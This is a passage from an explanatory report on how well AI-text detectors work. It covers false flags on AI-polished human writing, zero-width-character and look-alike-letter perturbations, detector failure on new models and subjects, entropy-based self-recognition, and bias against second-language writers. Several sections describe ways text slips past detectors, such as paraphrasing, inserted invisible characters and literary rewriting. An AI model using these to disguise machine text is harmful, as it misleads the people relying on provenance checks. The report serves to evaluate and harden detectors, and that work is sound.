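*Attacking Only Half the Data* reports on nine detectors at thresholds that flag 1% of untouched human documents. After a paraphrasing model reworded the human documents, Binoculars flagged 14% of them, RADAR flagged 3%, and Fast-DetectGPT flagged between 7% and 20%, depending on its scoring model. On a second collection, RADAR flagged 37% of human documents that had been translated into another language and back.

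### The same test in Arabic

*AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 400 Arabic articles published in 2020 or earlier. Ten models polished each article four times, with requests to change 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the words. The researchers tested commercial detectors by hand on 100 of the articles and their polished versions. Originality.ai flagged 8 of the 100 originals as AI-written, and 88 after Mistral or Gemma 3 polished them when asked to change 10% of the words.

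Most of the models had changed much more than 10%, however. Almohaimeed and colleagues report the Jaccard similarity of the two versions, which is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. If a model replaces a share r of the words with new ones, the similarity is

J = (1 − r) / (1 + r)

so r = (1 − J) / (1 + J). For Mistral, J was 0.65, which gives r = 0.21. The table applies this formula to all ten models.

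| Polishing model, asked to change 10% | Estimated share of words replaced | Human articles flagged by Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 26% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 18% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 77% |
| Mistral | 21% | 88% |
| Llama 4 | 21% | 29% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 | 38% | 88% |
| Qwen 3 | 47% | 82% |
| Kimi K2 | 51% | 72% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 kept to the requested 10%, and its polishing added two flags to the original eight. The estimates of words changed may be somewhat high for all the models, because Arabic attaches words such as "and" and "the" to the following word, so a small edit can turn one written word into another. The amount of change explains only part of the result, since Mistral and Llama 4 replaced about the same share of words but Originality.ai flagged three times as many of Mistral's versions.

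The commercial results may also be unreliable. Originality.ai's accuracy was exactly the same at the 10% and 25% settings for all ten models, although most of the models changed clearly more words at 25%. Such a match would be very unlikely if the researchers had tested all the versions separately.

General-purpose models used as detectors had a similar problem. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 16% of the original articles and 42% after Llama 3 had polished them at the 10% setting.

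### Predicting how much a model changed

A yes-or-no detector has to put polished text on one side or the other. Thai and colleagues, three of whom list Pangram as an affiliation, built a detector called EditLens that instead estimates how much a model changed a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. They trained it in four steps:

1. Collect human reviews, stories, news articles and educational web pages from before the spread of language models.
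2. Have GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash edit the texts, using requests from a list of 303, such as "Fix any mistakes" or "Make it more descriptive". Also generate a fully machine-written counterpart to each text.
3. Measure how far each edited version is from its original.
4. Train a language model to predict that distance from the edited version alone.

For the third step they tried two measures. One is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and edited texts, where an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The other is the share of phrases in the edited version that have a close match in the original. If 150 of 200 phrases have one, the similarity is 0.75. This second measure doesn't count deleting sentences as editing, because every remaining phrase still has its match.

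To check the measures, three people who read a lot of machine text judged which of two edited versions had more AI editing. Their agreement with each other and with either measure was about 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measures are a reasonable but rough stand-in for human judgement.

EditLens never has access to the original, so the best it can do is estimate the average amount of editing behind texts like the one it receives:

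f(y) = E[Δ(X, y) | Y = y]

EditLens uses only the finished text to estimate how far it is from the unknown original. Suppose one user starts with a tidy draft and another with a rough one, and a model turns both into the same letter. EditLens has to give both letters the same score, although the model changed the rough draft far more.

Thai and colleagues compared EditLens with older detectors on human, AI-edited and AI-generated texts. They used thresholds from separate validation texts to sort the detectors' scores into these three classes. The table shows the F1 score for each class, which is high only if a detector finds most of the texts in that class and is usually right when it assigns a text to it.

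| Detector | Human | AI-edited | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 54.7 | 37.4 | 58.4 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.1 | 61.0 | 84.4 |
| Pangram | 76.4 | 43.2 | 89.0 |
| GPTZero | 77.3 | 50.9 | 89.8 |
| EditLens | 90.4 | 86.8 | 94.1 |

EditLens had an advantage because it was trained on the same kinds of text and edits that the test used, and because three of the other detectors were built to give a yes-or-no answer. Its average F1 score fell from 90.4 to 86.6 on emails, which it had not trained on, and to 85.0 on texts written or edited by a Llama model that was also new to it. Both scores are still well above those of the other detectors on the main test.

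The scores also rose with the amount of editing. On Saha and Feizi's polished texts, the scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of the text that had changed, while Pangram's scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1. In another test, a model edited the same human text five times in a row, and the average score rose after every edit. Editing a model-written text hardly changed the score (−0.05 on average, compared with +0.38 for a human text).

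The type of edit requested also makes a large difference to the score. Thai and colleagues applied nine of Grammarly's standard edits to 197 human texts. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced some of the highest. A developer who wanted to allow proofreading but detect heavier rewriting could set a threshold between those low and high scores.

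### An outside test of EditLens

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, tested smaller published versions of EditLens on a new collection. Three open models edited 1,000 human documents from Wikipedia, WikiHow, Reddit and scientific abstracts, producing 273,420 edited texts for the main analysis. The better version had an AUROC of 0.97 for telling edited from human text, and it caught 91% of edited texts at a threshold that flagged 5% of human ones. Its AUROC for telling edited from fully generated text was only 0.85.

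The second comparison matters more to a developer who wants to let polished messages through. A much simpler classifier did better on it, with an AUROC of 0.98, using 14 measurements of style such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary. Shan and colleagues found that generated text typically has a more varied vocabulary than human text and uses words more evenly. Editing a human text barely changed either property. It mainly lowered the share of content words, such as nouns and verbs, relative to words such as "the" and "of", so by these measurements edited text isn't halfway between human and generated text.

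The simple classifier was weak at telling edited from human text, with an AUROC of 0.80. Averaging its score with EditLens's gave 0.94 on that task and 0.99 on edited versus generated text, so a developer could reasonably use both. However, the simple classifier had trained on edits by the same three models, and EditLens had not. EditLens may also have had an advantage, because the editing requests came from its developers' list.

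The table shows how edited text is classified when the threshold is set to separate human text from fully generated text. The share of words changed is the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer text.

| Share of words changed | Edited texts | Classified as machine-written by EditLens |
|---|---|---|
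| Up to 20% | 6,416 | 14.6% |
| 20–40% | 25,789 | 64.1% |
| 40–60% | 96,223 | 85.8% |
| 60–80% | 141,718 | 94.3% |
| Over 80% | 3,274 | 92.0% |

A third of the requests asked the models to change 30% of the words, a third asked for 50%, and a third asked for 70%. More than half of the edited texts changed by 60% or more. As in the Arabic test, models tended to edit more heavily than requested, so a user who asks for a light polish may get back text that a detector reasonably classifies as the model's wording.

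### A model's text revised by a person

Much less evidence covers human editing of a model's text. Thai and colleagues ran EditLens on BEEMO, a collection of model answers that expert editors had revised. The score fell after editing in 88.9% of the documents, by 0.33 on average, but the size of the drop varied a good deal. *MixDetect* (2026) reports that the score from a newer detector of AI editing also drops when people edit a model's text. That score stays nearly the same when people edit a human text, so the detector doesn't simply react to any revision.

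These drops make it hard for a filter to tell reworked model text from polished human text. In the outside test, Shan and colleagues got the best results by treating scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as edited human text and anything higher as generated. A model's answer that starts near 1 and loses 0.33 ends up near the upper boundary, and further revision could take it well below. A heavily polished human letter can have the same score. If the developer lets both through, the filter misses model text that users have reworked, but flagging both also flags people for having their own letters polished.

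A single score can't show whether a person or a model wrote the first draft, because it measures only how much of the wording looks like a model's. The style measurements might help if a person's revisions leave different traces from a model's polishing, but Shan and colleagues studied only edits to human documents. Geng and Poibeau cite 2024 work by Lau and Zubiaga in which yes-or-no detectors became less accurate as people revised the machine text more.

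Some people also reword a model's text deliberately to avoid detection, which makes a low score even weaker evidence that a person wrote it.

### Typed and pasted sentences in one passage

One score for a whole message also hides where the model's wording is. A long letter with one pasted paragraph can get the same score as a letter that a model touched up throughout. *MixDetect* deals with this by scoring individual words and splitting the overall amount of editing into two parts:

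overall editing = scope × intensity

Scope is how much of the text was edited, and intensity is how heavily that part was edited. Suppose a model rewrote a tenth of one letter almost completely (scope 0.1, intensity 0.9) and made small changes nearly everywhere in another (scope 0.9, intensity 0.1). The overall figure, scope times intensity, is 0.09 for both, but only the first letter contains a paragraph that might have come from an earlier conversation.

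Two versions of the detector give overall scores that agree closely with EditLens's, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.94, but this doesn't show that they mark the right words. Short length is also a problem when a detector judges smaller pieces, since a single pasted sentence may contain only 20 words of evidence.

Other methods look for the boundary between human and machine passages, or classify each sentence separately. Thai and colleagues consider these methods unsuitable for much of today's collaborative writing, in which people and models repeatedly revise each other's sentences and leave no clean boundary. The methods suit an assistant's inputs better than essays, because a user who types a question above a pasted answer leaves a boundary. A developer who controls the text box could also record which characters were pasted. That wouldn't show who wrote the pasted text, but the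 developer could then run the detector on it alone.

### Invisible characters and input cleaning

Text copied from a web page or document may contain zero-width characters, even if nobody has edited it. These characters take up no space on the screen and can, for example, mark where a long word may be split across two lines. A reader won't notice them, but a detector receives them as part of the input.

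*Attacking Only Half the Data* measures how such characters affect detectors. It makes the same changes to human and machine text, whereas most earlier tests altered only the machine text and compared it with untouched human text. It uses 1,440 human and 720 machine documents from each of two public collections, RAID and DetectRL. It sets the detection thresholds on half of the untouched human documents, at a false-positive rate of 1%, and keeps them the same after the changes.

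The Log-likelihood detector's results on RAID show why it matters to alter both the human and machine documents. Its AUROC was 0.75 before any changes. It rose to nearly 1 when only the machine documents contained zero-width characters, but fell to 0.58 when both sets did, because the detector had been reacting to the characters and not to the writing. The table shows how many human documents each detector flagged when both sets contained the characters.

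| Detector | RAID: human documents flagged | DetectRL: human documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 98% | 100% |
| Log-rank | 81% | 100% |
| Binoculars | 62% | 31% |
| Lastde, which tracks how predictability varies through a text | 10% | 68% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | 2% | 1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with Falcon-7B models | 99.9% | 99% |

RADAR and a RoBERTa classifier flagged none of the altered human documents in RAID. Fast-DetectGPT falsely flagged almost none of them with one set of scoring models but almost all of them with a Falcon pair, even though the Falcon pair did better on unaltered text. A developer therefore can't assume that one version of a detector will avoid false flags because another version did.

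These figures come from an extreme test, which added so many zero-width characters that no three-character sequence from the original text survived. A paragraph copied from a web page would normally contain a few at most, though *Attacking Only Half the Data* does not report how often ordinary copying introduces them. Misspellings, extra spaces, added paragraph breaks and missing articles are more common accidents, and no detector flagged more than about 2% of the human documents in RAID after any of these changes.

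Cleaning the text first removes the problem at almost no cost. The procedure has four steps:

1. Delete zero-width characters.
2. Replace letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones, such as the Cyrillic "а", with the Latin letter, using a table of 47 pairs.
3. Apply NFKC, a Unicode standard that converts variant forms of a character to one plain form.
4. Replace each run of spaces with a single space.

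Cleaning restored 97% of the documents with zero-width characters exactly, and log-likelihood's false-positive rate on those documents fell from 98.5% to 1.0%. But when the researchers used Unicode's full list of 1,861 look-alike characters instead of the short table, cleaning altered 15% of clean documents, compared with 3%, and four of the nine detectors wrongly flagged more human text.

Both collections contain only English, and the same rules could damage text in other languages. Persian spelling uses a zero-width character inside many words, and Russian is written in Cyrillic letters. A developer should therefore clean only the copy that goes to the detector, choose the rules by language, and set the thresholds using human messages cleaned the same way.

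## Do detectors recognise text from other companies' models?

Companies keep releasing new models, so a detector often has to judge text from a model that wasn't represented in its training data. In tests of this published in 2026, some detectors lost only a few percentage points on a new model, while one missed more than 60% of GPT-5's documents. A new subject often reduced performance more than a new model did, because it led detectors to flag human writing.

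### Why a detector can miss a new model

A trained detector learns whatever separates the human texts from the machine texts in its training set. If only a few generators produced the machine texts, the detector may learn patterns specific to those generators, and it will tend to label text from a new model as human if the text lacks those patterns. A zero-shot detector's scores depend on how well its scoring model predicts the generator's words, which also varies between generators.

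A detector can learn accidental differences between human and machine text. The classifiers in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* use 30 measurements of a text, such as its number of paragraphs, grammatical mistakes and different words. Some were trained on PAN, a collection of essays, news and fiction with machine text by GPT-4o and a few other models. Others were trained on COLING, a larger and more varied collection with text by GPT-4, Claude, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and others. The most influential measurement was the variety of parts of speech on PAN and the number of paragraphs on COLING. The machine texts that the best COLING classifier caught had a median of one paragraph, while the human texts that it correctly passed had a median of 17. A model that breaks its answers into many paragraphs would therefore be more likely to escape this classifier, although anyone can change the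 number of paragraphs by adding or removing line breaks.

A difference between human and machine text can also hold for many models and reverse for the next one. Park and Kim (2026), in *Relational Over-Regularization*, measured how similar each sentence in a document is to the next, then calculated the variance of those similarities. In four public collections, machine text had a higher average variance than human text. They attribute this to models restating the topic at paragraph breaks and reusing stock transitions, which makes some neighbouring sentences unusually alike. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's documents fitted this pattern, averaging 0.0023 compared with 0.0011 for human documents, but GPT-5's averaged 0.0008. A detector that has learned to associate high variance with machines will tend to pass GPT-5's text, and lowering its threshold to catch that text would also flag many human documents.

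Park and Kim also report the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the shares of two groups that fall below the same value. The distance between human and Gemini documents was 0.65, so a detector using the best threshold on variance alone would flag Gemini documents at a rate 65 percentage points higher than human ones. For GPT-5 the distance was 0.24, and the detector would have to flag documents with low variance instead of high.

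### Tests in which new models escaped

Park and Kim used these similarities in a graph-based detector, which links a document's sentences if they are next to each other or close in meaning. Each link has several numbers attached, including the similarity of the two sentences minus the document's average. The detector was 97% accurate on new documents from the four collections it had trained on. They then tested it, without retraining, on three newer models, using 500 documents from each model and the same 500 human documents each time. The table compares it with CoCo, an earlier graph-based detector.

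| Generator | Park and Kim's detector: accuracy | Park and Kim's detector: machine text missed | CoCo: accuracy | CoCo: machine text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 20% | 86% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 69% | 62% | 69% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 92% | 15% | 90% | 3% |

Park and Kim's detector wrongly flagged 0.7% of the human documents and CoCo flagged 18%, so CoCo's lower miss rates come partly from flagging more text overall. Both were 69% accurate on GPT-5, in a test where a detector that flagged nothing would have been 50% accurate. Adding GPT-5's text to the training data helped but didn't fully solve the problem. Park and Kim's detector also had a much higher false-positive rate on short documents, flagging between 64% and 71% of human text under 500 characters (roughly 80 words) in two of the three tests.

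Several other detectors seem to have done much worse on the new models. SeqXGPT, a trained detector, fell from 93% accuracy on the original collections to between 57% and 61% on the new models. These comparisons are less certain, because SeqXGPT's reported false-positive rate varied from 33% to 43% between tests that used the same human documents. With a fixed threshold, it should have flagged the same human documents every time.

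In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, the results for new models depended heavily on the classifier. The researchers took the best classifier from each of two training collections and tested both on text from three models released after the collections were complete.

| Generator | Texts | Missed by the PAN classifier | Missed by the COLING classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 761 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
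| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,049 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 228 | 0.4% | 18.4% |

The COLING classifier's 3.4% miss rate on GPT-5.2 is weak evidence that it can recognise that model's text, because it wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74%) on COLING's own test set. The GPT-5.2 test contained no human text, so it could not measure false positives. The PAN classifier's result is more informative, because on PAN's own test set it flagged 6% of human texts and missed only 2% of machine texts. Its miss rate on GPT-5.2 was more than ten times as high. The two classifiers also use different algorithms, so the training set may not explain all of the difference between their results.

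In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, Hao (2026) varied the model that wrote the essays and kept almost everything else the same. Hao works at ETS, which runs the GRE, a graduate admissions exam. Seven OpenAI models each wrote 400 essays of about 500 words on two public GRE questions, and Hao added 200 human essays on the same questions. Most of these models don't reveal their word probabilities, so he used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of each essay and its sentences. For each model, he then trained a classifier on 300 of that model's essays and 100 human ones, and tested it on 100 essays from every model and the other 100 human essays.

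Each classifier recognised its own model's essays well. The classifiers for GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini also recognised essays by the other four models in this group, with AUROCs above 0.8 and often above 0.9. The GPT-5 classifier recognised o4-mini's essays, and vice versa, but classifiers from either group did poorly on essays by the other group.

Hao's study had only 100 human test essays, on two questions, so it can't show how these classifiers would perform at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It does show that the company behind a model is a poor guide to whether a detector will recognise the model's text, since OpenAI made all seven models. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) found a similar gap between two Meta models. A classifier trained on text by Llama 2 13B had an AUROC of 0.99 on new text by the same model, but 0.82 on text by the later Llama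 3.1 8B. A developer's detector could therefore become less reliable on the company's own text when the developer replaces its model.

### Detectors trained on many models

Training a detector on text from more models helps. Hao trained a classifier on essays from all seven models, and it recognised each model's essays very well. But this result covers only models whose text is in the training set, and a new model's answers can reach an assistant on the day the model is released.

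*SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) tests how well a detector trained on varied data recognises text from a model it was not trained on. The researchers took proofs and ordinary paragraphs from mathematics-heavy papers that predate ChatGPT. For each passage, they gave one of 15 models the rest of the paper and had it write a replacement in the same style. They then trained three detectors on the human and machine versions. One uses LaTeX, the code mathematicians write papers in, another uses text extracted from the finished PDF, and the third, SnapJudge, uses an image of the page.

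To test the detectors on unseen models, Huang and colleagues left out GPT-5.1, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro one at a time. Each time, they trained the detectors on text from the other 14 models and tested them on text from the missing one. The thresholds flagged 0.1% of human passages.

| Detector and type of passage | Machine text caught, generator included in training | Machine text caught, generator left out |
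|---|---|---|
| SnapJudge, proofs | 88.0% | 81.2% |
| SnapJudge, ordinary paragraphs | 84.7% | 80.6% |
| LaTeX detector, proofs | 85.5% | 74.5% |

SnapJudge still caught about four in five passages by an unfamiliar model, at a much stricter threshold than in Park and Kim's tests. But its misses on proofs rose from 12% to 19%. The detector that used extracted text caught only 67% of proofs by models left out of its training.

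Huang and colleagues suspect that the LaTeX detector lost more because it relied on markup. For example, some models mark a formula with dollar signs and others use backslashes and brackets, though the printed result is the same. Pasted chatbot answers contain similar marks, such as asterisks for bold type. If models use these differently, removing them might help a detector recognise text from new models, but it could also remove useful evidence about familiar ones.

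The test was not quite equivalent to testing on a new company's model, because when the researchers left out GPT-5.1, they kept o4-mini, also from OpenAI, in the training set. The reported figures are also averages over the four models, so text from one of them could have gone undetected more often than the figures suggest.

Zero-shot detectors did badly on the same material, and worst on text from the most capable models. With thresholds that flagged 0.1% of human passages, Binoculars, run on the LaTeX code, caught 10% of ordinary paragraphs by the ten open models and 0.2% of those by the five models from leading companies. Fast-DetectGPT caught 15% and 1%. Both detectors use small scoring models that are several years old, which may explain part of the gap. A developer can't close the gap by adding training examples.

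In Epoch AI's comparison, commercial detectors did much better on text from several companies' models, though Pangram missed Gemini's imitations of scientific writing four times as often as Claude's. Vendors may already have trained their detectors on text from the models tested, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would detect text from a new model on the day of its release.

### A new subject can matter more than a new model

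When a detector fails on a new collection, the cause could be the generator, the subject or both. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, separated these causes using FAID, a collection of academic writing. They trained a RoBERTa classifier to label texts as human, machine or mixed. The training texts were student theses and paper abstracts, with machine text by models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama families. They used essays from IELTS, an English-language exam, as the new subject, and models from the Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families as the new generators.

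| Test texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Familiar subjects, familiar generators | 93.7% |
| Familiar subjects, new generators | 92.7% |
| New subject, familiar generators | 72.7% |
| New subject, new generators | 67.7% |

Accuracy fell by one percentage point when only the generator changed and by 21 points when only the subject changed. The comparison probably understates the effect of a new generator, because Gemma and Gemini both come from Google. The texts also differed in more than subject, since a timed exam essay and a thesis have different lengths and purposes, and their writers often differ in their command of English. After some extra training on exam essays, accuracy rose to 91.5% with familiar generators and 88.2% with new ones.

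Shen and colleagues then used MAGE, a larger collection covering ten kinds of writing, including news and restaurant reviews, with text by 27 generators. They trained a detector on nine kinds and tested it on the tenth, keeping the generators the same. With thresholds that flagged 1% of the human texts, the detector caught an average of 59% of the machine text, ranging from 27% on one news collection to 87% on posts from a Reddit debating forum. A detector trained on all ten kinds caught an average of 80%.

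These figures are generous because they apply only if someone has adjusted the threshold to the new kind of writing. Before any adjustment, the detector gave 60% of human texts (3,019 of 5,000) a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written. The average AUROC was still 0.93 because most machine texts scored slightly higher. But at any ordinary threshold, the detector would flag most human texts on subjects unfamiliar to it.

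Baidya and colleagues also conclude that a change of subject is the main obstacle. They trained five classifiers on HC3, a collection of answers by people and by ChatGPT, and tested them on text from five open models not included in HC3. When the new models answered HC3's questions, the RoBERTa classifier's AUROC was between 0.976 and 0.993. On questions from a second collection, ELI5, the DeBERTa classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.61, whichever model had written the answers, while the ELECTRA classifier's was between 0.91 and 0.97.

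ELI5 takes its questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and 69% of the questions in HC3 come from the same forum, so the subjects can't have changed very much. Some difference in how the two collections were put together, such as their formatting, may have caused the failure rather than a change of subject. The human texts were part of the problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, the RoBERTa classifier gave human answers an average score of 0.08 in HC3 and 0.48 in ELI5.

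A detector's false-positive rate depends only on human text, so a new model from any company leaves it unchanged as long as the detector and its threshold stay the same. The new model can only make the detector miss more AI text. An unfamiliar subject, however, can make the detector flag text that people wrote entirely themselves, and an assistant's users may change the subject with every message.

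Detectors can also miss AI text on a subject that is new to them. In Huang and colleagues' test, Pangram 4 was run on text extracted from PDFs, using its own labels. It detected 69% of ordinary paragraphs by the five leading models but only 32% of their proofs, and it wrongly flagged one of 3,000 human passages. Pangram leaves mathematical prompts out of its own evaluation, and its standard thresholds were evidently too strict for this material. Resetting them to flag 0.1% of the human passages raised detection to 87% for ordinary paragraphs and 66% for proofs.

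Detectors can stay accurate on new subjects. Huang and colleagues trained detectors on scientific papers and tested them on four public collections of other writing. At their standard thresholds, the detectors flagged no more than 0.02% of the human texts in any collection. The text-based version caught between 82% and 100% of the machine text with thresholds set at 0.1%. Their main detectors use a language model with 27 billion parameters, while the largest RoBERTa that Shen and colleagues used has 355 million. Huang and colleagues also used about 350,000 human passages to set their thresholds. Either difference might explain why their detectors stayed more accurate.

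Variety in the training data seems to help too. Shen and colleagues trained a RoBERTa detector on peer reviews. It caught nearly all machine-written reviews with a 1% false-positive rate, but only 3% of the machine text in MAGE. The detector they trained on MAGE caught 90% of the machine text in HC3 on average. But when they trained on several collections together, detection on a collection they had left out still fell well short of its usual level.

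Two easier remedies gave partial improvements. Shen and colleagues prepared a detector to adapt quickly, then adapted it using ten human and ten machine texts of the new kind of writing. In the test on MAGE's ten kinds of writing, this raised the average share of machine text caught from 59% to 62%, and combining the adapted detector with the original raised it to 69%. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, the best PAN classifier had an average F1 score of 64 on a third collection, and combining four kinds of classifier raised the score to 95. An assistant could combine detectors for every message, but it could use adapted ones only for kinds of writing that its developer had anticipated.

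### Can a model recognise its own text?

A developer may care most about text from its own model, because that text could have come from one of the user's earlier conversations with the same assistant. The developer also has access to the probabilities its model computes while reading a message, which outside detectors usually lack. Two groups of researchers have looked for signs that models recognise their own text, one by examining those probabilities and the other by asking models directly.

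Asvin G. and Lindsey reported in May 2026 that models read their own text with lower output entropy than text by other models. Entropy measures how spread out a model's predictions are before it reaches the next token:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

The sum covers every token v that could come next. If a model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.39 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is 1.03 nats. Entropy measures only how certain the model was before the next token appeared, whereas perplexity also depends on which token that was.

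The effect appeared in post-trained models, which have had extra training to turn a text predictor into an assistant. It appeared even when the text was in the user's turn, where a pasted answer would be, so the finding is directly relevant to carried-over text. The difference was close to zero in a model with 2 billion parameters but between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in models with 70 billion. A reduction of 0.1 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 10% fewer equally likely tokens, and 0.4 nats to 33% fewer.

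These are averages over groups of texts from only 20 prompts, and Asvin G. and Lindsey give no error rate for a single passage. The error rate depends on how much entropy varies from one passage to another. Suppose that own-model passages average 0.2 nats lower than passages by other models, and that the scores in both groups follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ. Then

AUROC = Φ(0.2 / (σ√2))

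where Φ is again the normal distribution function. The next table applies this to three invented values of σ.

| Standard deviation between passages | AUROC | Own-model passages caught when 1% of other models' passages are wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 0.92 | 37% |
| 0.2 nats | 0.76 | 9% |
| 0.3 nats | 0.68 | 5% |

A detector with the same difference in averages could therefore be moderately useful or nearly useless. The variation would be larger on short passages, and entropy, like perplexity, also depends on the subject. A filter would also have to distinguish own-model text from users' own writing, so a developer would need to measure the entropy of many human messages on the same subjects.

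Asking the model directly is simpler, but it doesn't seem to work. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested this on ten models, and they did about as well as chance. This doesn't contradict the entropy result, because a model's probabilities can differ between two groups of text without the model being able to use that difference when it answers a question about them.

Baidya and colleagues make the stronger claim that "a model cannot reliably detect its own outputs". They base it on Mistral-7B, which had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 when they used it to separate human answers from machine answers, including some of its own. An AUROC well below chance suggests that the scores were reversed. The researchers had similar results with Llama 2, as low as 0.36, until they corrected a mistake in their set-up and it reached 0.81. The Mistral figures may have the same cause, so they are poor evidence about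 self-recognition.

Some models can tell machine writing from human writing very well when asked, as Gemini 4 Carbon did in Desai and colleagues' test. But the test didn't measure whether they could identify which machine wrote a document, which is harder. Models also aren't obviously better at detecting text from their own company's models. In Baidya and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had an AUROC of 0.85 on answers by OpenAI's ChatGPT and 0.91 on answers by Mistral's model, although the two sets contained different questions.

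### What a developer can infer

If a well-tested detector flags a passage on a familiar subject, the developer has good reason to think that some language model produced the wording. But in Hao's study, a classifier trained only on GPT-4's essays also recognised essays by o1 and o3-mini. A developer who trains a detector only on its own model's text therefore can't assume that every flagged passage came from that model.

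Searching stored conversations, where possible, is a better way to identify own-model text. Entropy might help to estimate how much own-model text a large collection of passages contains, since the published evidence is about averages. Suppose a developer has a thousand passages known to be machine-written, with an average entropy of 1.15 nats. If own-model text on the same subjects averages 1.0 nats and other models' text averages 1.2, about a quarter of the collection would be own-model text. The calculation can't identify which passages those are. It also applies to only one version of the model, and a conversation from last year may contain text from a version the developer has since replaced.

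When a detector doesn't flag a passage, the developer can rule out a given model only if someone has tested the detector on that model. Checking how closely a new model's text resembles familiar machine text can't replace that test. Baidya and colleagues found that, if anything, detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers did worse on models whose text was more like ChatGPT's, the opposite of what they had expected. Two Qwen models were among the closest to ChatGPT by the study's measures, yet caused some of the largest falls in AUROC.

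Anyone with access to the new model can easily test a detector directly by having the model write a few hundred passages. If the detector catches 240 out of 300, its true-positive rate on passages of that kind is probably between 75% and 85%. The test should include short answers as well as essays, and should cover the subjects users bring up. Checking the false-positive rate on those subjects still requires human-written messages.

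## Whose own writing is wrongly flagged?

A false-positive rate averages over many writers, so it can hide large differences between them. Suppose a tenth of the messages an assistant receives come from people writing in a second language, and a detector wrongly flags 8.2% of their messages and 0.2% of everyone else's. Its overall false-positive rate is 1%, but 82% of the wrong flags fall on the second-language writers.

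Several detectors available in early 2023 flagged second-language writers far more often than native speakers. Later studies found anything from a large gap to none, depending on the detector, the language and the kind of text.

### Seven detectors and 91 exam essays

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the 15 March 2023 versions of seven detectors: Originality.ai, Quill.org, Sapling, Crossplag, GPTZero, ZeroGPT and OpenAI's GPT-2 detector. They ran the detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL (an English exam for non-native speakers), all from 2020 or earlier and taken from a Chinese educational forum. For comparison, they used 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 years old.

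On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) mistakenly gives this last figure, nearly 98%, as the rate for a single detector. It is higher than a single detector's rate because it includes every essay that any of the seven flagged.

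The small samples, which Liang and colleagues acknowledge, can't explain the result. With 91 essays, the margin of error for one detector is about 10 percentage points, and the average gap was 56 points. The choice of essays is a bigger problem, because the two groups differed in more than their first language. They answered different questions, and the Americans were children, who probably made more spelling mistakes. Mistakes make a text harder to predict and so less likely to look machine-written. The TOEFL writers were presumably mostly Chinese speakers, so the results may not apply to people with other first languages.

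Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to perplexity, which is low when a language model finds text easy to predict. People with a limited vocabulary tend to use common words and simple constructions, which lower it. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays. Liang and colleagues also measured the perplexity of abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted by ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline was two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English isn't the native language had lower perplexity, even after allowing for the papers' review scores. But the country where someone works is only a rough guide to their first language, and this part of the study didn't run the detectors.

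To test the explanation, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT change the vocabulary of both sets of essays. They asked it to "Enhance the word choices to sound more like that of a native speaker" in the TOEFL essays, and to simplify the words in the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them.

| Essays | Flagged as written | Flagged after ChatGPT changed the words |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL | 61.2% | 11.8% |
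| US eighth grade | 5.2% | 56.7% |

The flags on the simplified American essays may not be errors, because those essays contained ChatGPT's wording. But the enriched TOEFL essays also contained ChatGPT's wording, and the detectors flagged them much less often than the originals. The detectors were evidently reacting more to plain vocabulary than to ChatGPT's involvement.

The weakness that makes a detector flag a learner's plain English can also let a model's ornate prose through. When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rewrite its own college admissions essays in literary language, the highest detection rate fell from 100% to 13%.

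### Replies from vendors and test makers

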